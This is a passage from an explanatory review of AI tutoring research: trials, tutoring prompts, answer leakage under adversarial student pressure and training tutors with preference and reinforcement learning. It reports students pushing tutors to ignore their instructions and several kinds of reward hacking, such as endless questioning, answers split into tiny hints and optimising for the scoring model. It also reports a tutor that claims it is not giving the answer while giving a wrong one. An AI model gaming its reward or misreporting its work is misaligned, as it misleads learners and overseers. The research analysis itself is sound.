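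Good materials are not enough by themselves. The assistant at the University of Maryland also drew on materials chosen by instructors, but few students opened it. Time in class may matter more. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths tutor for which teachers in Arizona assigned the problems. About half of 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised test than similar students who used it less. This was not a randomised trial, and the students who practised more may simply have been more motivated.

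The comparison group can change a result as much as the tutor does. In the fencing experiment, the tutor's lead on practised skills was 13 points over the bare equation but 6 points over a standard explanation. Contractor and Reyes warn that this problem affects the whole field, since a trial that compares AI with a good alternative measures only the difference between them. The 0.15 SD in Taipei is the benefit of adaptive practice for students who already had an AI tutor, not the effect of the tutor itself. The Khanmigo estimate would probably have been higher if the other students had practised less, and the Sierra Leone estimate lower if the other classes had also had tablets and structured work in pairs.

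### No test of weaker and stronger models

These trials also did not directly test whether general capability makes a better tutor, since none randomly assigned students to a weaker or a stronger model under the same tutoring instructions. Each trial had its own subject, students and exam, so a larger gain with one company's model provides almost no evidence that the model itself is a better tutor.

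Six weeks into its trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro in every class that was using Gemini. The students took only one test afterwards, so the effect of the new model can't be separated from that of the rest of the trial.

In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues used one model and randomly assigned students to different system prompts for the tutor, in addition to varying the order of problems. All the prompts forbade direct answers and differed only in teaching emphasis. The researchers found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement between the prompts. Once a tutor has stopped giving answers, the details of its instructions may matter less than which problem the student does next. However, the trial could only just detect an effect of 0.15 SD, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

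Detecting a difference between two models would probably take a large trial, because both groups would have a working tutor. For the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference of d standard deviations at the 5% level, a simple trial needs roughly

students per group = 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.24 SD requires about 280 students in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 SD requires 1,600. The fencing experiment had about 100. A pretest that predicted half of the variation in final scores would halve the required numbers.

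Such a trial would be affordable online. Asher and his colleagues paid each participant $4 for a session of about 20 minutes, and the tutor cost about 12 cents a person. At those rates, two groups of 1,600 people would cost around $13,000, plus a little more for people who already know the material. The researchers have published their prompts, so someone could repeat the experiment and change only the model.

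A trial in schools would be much harder. Researchers often have to assign whole classes instead of individual students, and students in the same class tend to have similar results, so each extra student adds less information. The Sierra Leone trial had 1,763 students, but its confidence interval was still 0.46 SD wide, far too wide to distinguish two models whose effects differ by 0.1 SD.

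## Instructing and training models to tutor

A developer can make a chatbot a better tutor by giving it new instructions or by training it further. Instructions are easy to change and can have a large effect, as the detailed prompt in TutorMoments did. Training takes more work, but the model may then keep tutoring even when its prompt is vague or a student begs for the answer.

### What a tutoring prompt contains

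*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* used a short prompt that tells the model to act as a teacher, never reveal the answer and aim for complete understanding, even if the student can already solve the problem. It also tells the model to keep its replies fairly short and end the conversation once the work is done. The prompt includes the maths problem but not its solution, whereas the guarded tutor in Turkey also had the solution and a list of common mistakes.

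A prompt like this lists what to avoid but gives little guidance on how to respond to a particular mistake. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* compared two ways of supplying that guidance. One was a three-step method based on interviews with expert tutors. For the other, GPT-4o read real conversations in which a novice and an expert had each replied to the same mistake, and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. GPT-4o wrote better replies with these steps in its prompt than with the interview-based method. People who had never tutored maths also wrote better replies with GPT-4o's steps than with the experts' own.

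In one example, a student says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. Without added guidance, GPT-4o works through the calculation and gives the answer, 56. When given the steps taken from the experts' conversations, it asks the student to find 6 × 9 and then add 2. The experts evidently knew more about tutoring than they could explain, so a developer may get a better prompt from transcripts of good tutoring than from interviews. The study rated single replies and did not measure whether students learned more.

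### Study modes and developers' guidelines

The large AI companies now offer ready-made tutoring instructions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it said the mode ran on custom system instructions written with teachers and other experts. These tell the model to ask questions, give hints, explain in small steps and check understanding. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that the model's behaviour would be somewhat inconsistent as a result. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

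Google describes Guided Learning, the feature it tested in Sierra Leone, in similar terms, with diagrams, videos and quizzes added. Anthropic's learning mode for Claude asks students how they would approach a problem or what evidence supports their conclusion. At launch, students could switch from any of these modes to the ordinary chatbot, so a study mode mainly helps students who want to do the work themselves.

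OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a developer sets up a maths tutor and tells it not to do students' work for them. A student then tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. Under the spec, the model should keep working through the problem with the student, because a developer's instructions normally take priority over a user's.

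Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats relying on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve, or if the model can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them. These rules are sensible, but to apply them the model needs some sign that the user is a learner. A student who pastes in a homework question without comment looks much like an adult who just needs the result.

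### When a student insists on the answer

Instructions not to reveal the answer often fail when a student pushes for it. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutor models 240 primary-school maths problems with their solutions, and told them to guide the student without revealing the answer. In messages the researchers had written in advance, the student repeatedly demanded the answer or tried to persuade the tutor to give it.

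They also tried two defences. In one, the tutor had to reason about how to guide the student before writing each reply. In the other, a second model checked whether the reply revealed the answer, and a third rewrote it if it did. The table shows how often each tutor revealed the answer at some point in the conversation.

| Tutor model | Ordinary tutoring prompt | Reasoned before each reply | Other models checked each reply |
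|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46% | 2% | 4% |

Both defences helped every model, but the larger Qwen model benefited far more than the smaller one. Noticing that a hint gives the answer away and thinking of a better one take reasoning, so general capability helps. Without a defence, though, even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed answers at high rates. GPT-5 revealed them much less often, but some of its hints gave away so much that they left the student little to do.

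Models trained as tutors were no better at withholding answers. SocraticLM gave away the answer 64% of the time, and a model trained on MathDial did so 67% of the time. The tutor from *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* gave it away 75% of the time, as often as the ordinary Qwen model it was trained from, although it took about eight turns on average to do so instead of five or six.

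A longer conversation gives a tutor more chances to reveal the answer. If the chance were 5% in each reply, independently of the others, the chance of revealing it at least once would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten replies and 64% over twenty. Real replies are not independent, but a tutor that rarely reveals the answer in any one reply can still do so in a large share of long sessions. Models can also follow other instructions less closely over time. Adak and colleagues mention a 2025 study of Spanish tutors in which models told to write at a learner's level drifted away from it as the conversation went on.

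Zhao and colleagues count every revealed answer as a failure, which suits graded assignments but not all tutoring. Persistent questioning may also work less well for a chatbot than for a human tutor. The LearnLM team at Google argues in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) that such questioning depends partly on students trusting and respecting their teacher.

### Training on tutoring conversations

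The simplest way to train a model to tutor is supervised training on examples of good tutoring replies. Few real tutoring conversations are public, so researchers often generate artificial ones. SocraticLM (2024), for instance, was trained on about 35,000 maths conversations written by language models playing different roles.

In *ConvoLearn*, Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) built a smaller collection of 2,134 partly artificial conversations about middle-school Earth science. They labelled the conversations for six aspects of teaching through dialogue and used them to train Mistral 7B. Qualified teachers rated the trained model as competitive with a strong commercial model, so a few thousand examples may be enough to change how a small model teaches.

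To check whether their labels were meaningful beyond their collection, Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on them and applied it to real classrooms. Its scores had statistically significant but small correlations with experts' ratings of the teaching, between 0.12 and 0.26, and so accounted for only about 1% to 7% of the variation in those ratings. Neither the ratings of the tutor nor the classroom comparison measured what students learned.

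Supervised training can also damage a model's other skills. Adak and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk, in which training on conversations between students and tutors reduced models' factual accuracy, reasoning and common sense. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* found similar losses in maths. SocraticLM solved 84.4% of a set of school maths problems, while the model its developers started from solved 89.3%. The researchers' own supervised training lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on the same problems from 86.8% to 79.5%, and on harder ones from 75.4% to 66.0%.

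One plausible cause is that tutors' replies are short and deliberately leave out the working, so a model that copies them practices not solving problems. The loss doesn't seem inevitable, though. Qwen's general knowledge improved slightly during the same training, and Liu and colleagues had included correct solutions among the examples when teaching models misconceptions, which kept the models good at algebra.

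### LearnLM and teaching as instruction following

Teachers disagree about good teaching, and the right approach depends on the lesson, so Google did not try to give LearnLM a single teaching style. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that Google instead used preference training to make the model better at following teaching instructions in its system prompt throughout a conversation. A school could tell such a model to withhold answers during homework and explain freely during revision. The drawback is that Google needed a large number of human preferences and experts to evaluate the results.

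Google later built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5 and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, 189 educators played students in 1,333 pairs of conversations without knowing which models they were talking to. Then 206 experts read the conversations and judged which tutor was better. Excluding ties, they chose Gemini in 73.2% of its match-ups. This was Google's test of its own model, and all five models are now old.

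The results depended on who judged the conversations. When educators playing students compared how well the models had helped them reach their learning goal, Gemini tied with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. Preference training on learners' own ratings could therefore produce a different tutor from training on observers' ratings, even when both groups are teachers.

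The arena did not measure learning. Unlike most specially trained tutors, LearnLM has been tested with real students, in the British trial, but people checked its messages. The trial also did not include the same model without its tutoring training, so we can't tell from it how much the training added.

### Training on the student's next answer

Preference training can reward teaching directly if something other than general helpfulness decides which reply wins. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, took conversations from MathDial and collected four possible tutor messages at each point. One came from the original human tutor, one from GPT-4o and two from smaller Llama models. Each message received a score

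score = w × chance of a correct reply + (1 − w) × rubric score

The chance comes from a model trained to predict whether a student will answer the next message correctly. Its AUC is 0.76, so its predictions are useful but far from perfect. GPT-4o scores each message on criteria such as whether it is accurate, identifies the error, gives a useful hint and withholds the answer, and the formula puts this rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set w to 0.5 and preferred one message to another only if their scores differed by more than 0.1.

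Suppose a thoughtful hint gives the student a 50% chance of answering correctly and has a rubric score of 0.9, while an easy question gives a 90% chance and has a rubric score of 0.6. With w = 0.5, the hint scores 0.70 and the question scores 0.75. These scores are too close to form a pair. With w = 0.8, the hint scores 0.58 and the question 0.84, so the model would learn to ask the easy question. With w = 0.2, the hint scores 0.82 and the question 0.66, so it would learn to give the hint.

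Scarlatos and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy GPT-4o's messages. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The formula for ordinary preference training implies that the difference in reward between replies A and B is

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(new probability of A / old probability of A) − ln(new probability of B / old probability of B)]

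DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula to adjust the model until the higher-scoring reply in each pair is likely to be preferred. The researchers chose a low β of 0.1, which lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour, because the tutor had to change a lot before the predicted chance of a correct answer rose much.

| Source of the tutor's messages | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Messages without false statements | Rubric score out of 10 |
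|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 99% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 99% | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 43% | 82% | 7.20 |
| Llama trained to copy the human tutors | 47% | 86% | 4.73 |
| Llama trained to copy GPT-4o | 47% | 95% | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 65% | 97% | 9.37 |

The small model nearly matched GPT-4o on the rubric and did much better on predicted answers. Copying human tutors lowered its rubric score. The drop may reflect GPT-4o's preferences as much as the quality of the human tutors, who were crowd workers, because GPT-4o was grading messages against its own.

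The gain from 47% to 65% is also less impressive than it looks, because the same prediction model chose the training pairs and marked the final test. The tutor may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly. Even an accurate prediction would not show learning, because a student can answer an easy question without understanding anything new. Scarlatos and colleagues included the rubric partly to discourage such oversimplified messages. They did not work with real students, which they call their most important limitation.

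### Rewarding a whole conversation

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* avoids rewarding the tutor for an easy next question by giving the reward only after the conversation ends. The researchers trained the tutor with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. The tutor was Qwen2.5 7B and the simulated student was Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on maths problems that the student could solve by itself between 1% and 60% of the time.

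For each problem, the tutor and student held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each one, the student wrote eight full solutions, and the share with the right answer became its success rate, s. A larger Qwen model also judged the conversation, twice for whether the tutor had given too much away and twice for whether it had been helpful in a natural, concise way. If all four verdicts were favourable, p was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The main reward was

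reward = s + (p − 1) × λ

An approved conversation thus earns the student's success rate, while a rejected one earns the success rate minus a penalty, λ.

Suppose one tutor reveals the solution and the student then gets six of eight attempts right. Another gives only hints, and the student gets four right. With λ = 0.75, the rewards are

revealed the solution: 6/8 + (0 − 1) × 0.75 = 0

gave hints: 4/8 + (1 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.5

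With no penalty, the first conversation would have the higher reward, 0.75. The two rewards are equal at λ = 0.25. If λ is above 1, a rejected conversation can never have a higher reward than an approved one, because the student's success can add at most 1.

The training method, called group relative policy optimization, scores each of the eight conversations about a problem by subtracting the group's average reward from that conversation's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four conversations earned 0.5 and four earned 0, the average and the standard deviation would both be 0.25, so the first four would score +1 and the other four −1. The method makes everything the tutor wrote in the conversations with positive scores more likely and everything it wrote in those with negative scores less likely. One training run cost about $400.

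The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a model from a different family judging whether the tutor had revealed the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Conversations in which it revealed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
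| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no tutoring training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7 | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With λ = 1.25, the trained tutor helped the student about as much as the untrained 14-billion-parameter model but revealed the solution about a third as often. The results do not change steadily with λ, so small differences between training runs probably mean little.

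The untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the student's success more than three times as much as the 7-billion-parameter version, but it also revealed the solution twice as often, although both were instructed not to. Giving away answers probably doesn't explain all of the larger model's advantage. DeepSeek V3 revealed far fewer solutions than the tutor trained with λ = 0 and still helped the student slightly more, perhaps because it made fewer mistakes in the maths.

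LearnLM had the opposite problem. It hardly ever revealed a solution, but the student barely improved. The researchers suggest that it is too reluctant to give direct help. A model that follows teaching instructions well will also follow bad ones, and LearnLM may have done so here, since the prompt forbade revealing the answer at any point.

### Subject skill after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning reduced the tutor's maths ability less than supervised training did. A version with a stricter penalty scored 86.1% on the school maths problems, down from 86.8% before training, and 73.6% on the harder ones, down from 75.4%. The researchers conclude that their method preserves problem-solving ability, but the losses were larger on *MathTutorBench*, where the share of problems solved fell from 87% to 79% for the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 and to 83% for the one with λ = 1.25.

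In one of the paper's examples, a student meant to square a number but pressed the square root key and got 9, and the task is to find what the answer should have been. The original number was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 asked the student to work out 9², gave 81 as the final answer, added that "we're not giving the answer away", and then congratulated the student for working it out alone.

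The paper presents this as good guidance, although the tutor gave the answer and got it wrong. DeepSeek V3 correctly reached 6,561 on the same problem but wrote out the whole solution. A good tutor needs to get the maths right, as DeepSeek V3 did, but reveal less of the solution than either model did.

The researchers measured success with a simulated student that could still see the conversation, so even the best result here shows a gain in performance, not necessarily in learning. They acknowledge that measuring learning properly would require testing students later and on different problems.

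### Which turn deserves the credit

Rewarding a whole conversation makes it hard to tell which part worked. If a tutor asks four useless questions and then one excellent one, and the student succeeds, training strengthens all five. Scoring each message separately solves this problem but again rewards the tutor for asking whatever the student can answer next.

Adak and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Xin Shi, Chao Zhang and others that forms preferences from both the quality of each tutor message and its estimated contribution to later success. The method estimates that contribution by continuing the conversation from a given point with a simulated student. Unlike DICE, which looks only at the student's next reply, it could in principle give credit to a diagnostic question that helps three turns later. It still depends on the simulated student reacting to that question as a real one would,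 and Adak and colleagues do not count it among the studies that measured human learning.

### Earning the reward without teaching

Any of these training targets can reward a tutor for something other than teaching. If the judges reward only withholding the answer, the tutor can keep asking questions and never help. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* reports a similar result when the reward left out the student's success. The tutor revealed the solution in only 3.4% of conversations, but the student's success rose by 7.6 points, less than with the same model before any training.

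Developers can discourage endless questions by rewarding a tutor for finishing. The same researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for ending a conversation early, and *PEARL* (2026) describes a penalty for unnecessarily long dialogues. However, such a penalty also makes revealing the answer more rewarding. If each turn reduced the reward by 0.05 and revealing the answer saved six turns, the tutor would gain 0.30 by revealing it, so the penalty for revealing answers would have to exceed 0.30. *PEARL* also puts its teaching scores on comparable scales before combining them, because otherwise the score that varies most would dominate the training.

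A tutor can also give away the answer in a hint without stating it. When the penalty was low, the Qwen tutor sometimes broke a solution into small pieces, such as asking the student for 2 + 3 when only that sum remained. A check for the final answer would miss this, as would the check Zhao and colleagues used, which first searched each message for the answer's digits.

No check can remove the problem entirely, because a useful hint has to make the answer easier to find. Jangra and Muresan (2025) tested hints from 18 open models in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* and found that more informative hints tended to give away more of the answer. In one example, a person asked to name the kingdom that includes *Candida* and *Trichophyton* guessed worms and then bacteria. The next hint connected the organisms with thrush and athlete's foot, and the person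 answered "fungus". That hint almost gives the answer to someone who knows that athlete's foot is a fungal infection, and tells anyone else little.

In the same study, 41 people answered about 22% more questions with hints than without, but rated only about 27% of the hints as informative. The automatic measures of hint quality only partly matched people's opinions, so a tutor trained to score well on them might not give hints that people find helpful. Jangra and Muresan measured success on the hinted questions, not what people could answer afterwards.

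Finally, a tutor can learn to guide only students like the simulated one it trained with. The Qwen tutor trained with a single student model whose prompt told it to collaborate with the teacher. Zhao and colleagues later tested that tutor with simulated students that asked for answers. The tutor revealed answers in 17% of conversations with a cooperative kind of student, and in 83% with a student model they had trained to be persistent.

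The Qwen tutor's developers changed the judge for the final test, which guards against a tutor that scores well only with the judge used in training. Testing with the same simulated student, however, can't reveal whether the tutor works well only with that student. A developer could train with several kinds of simulated student, including stubborn and nearly silent ones, and reserve at least one kind for the test. These students would still all be language models, so the only way to find out whether the training helps people is to give real students either the trained tutor or the model it came from, under the same prompt, and test them later without help.
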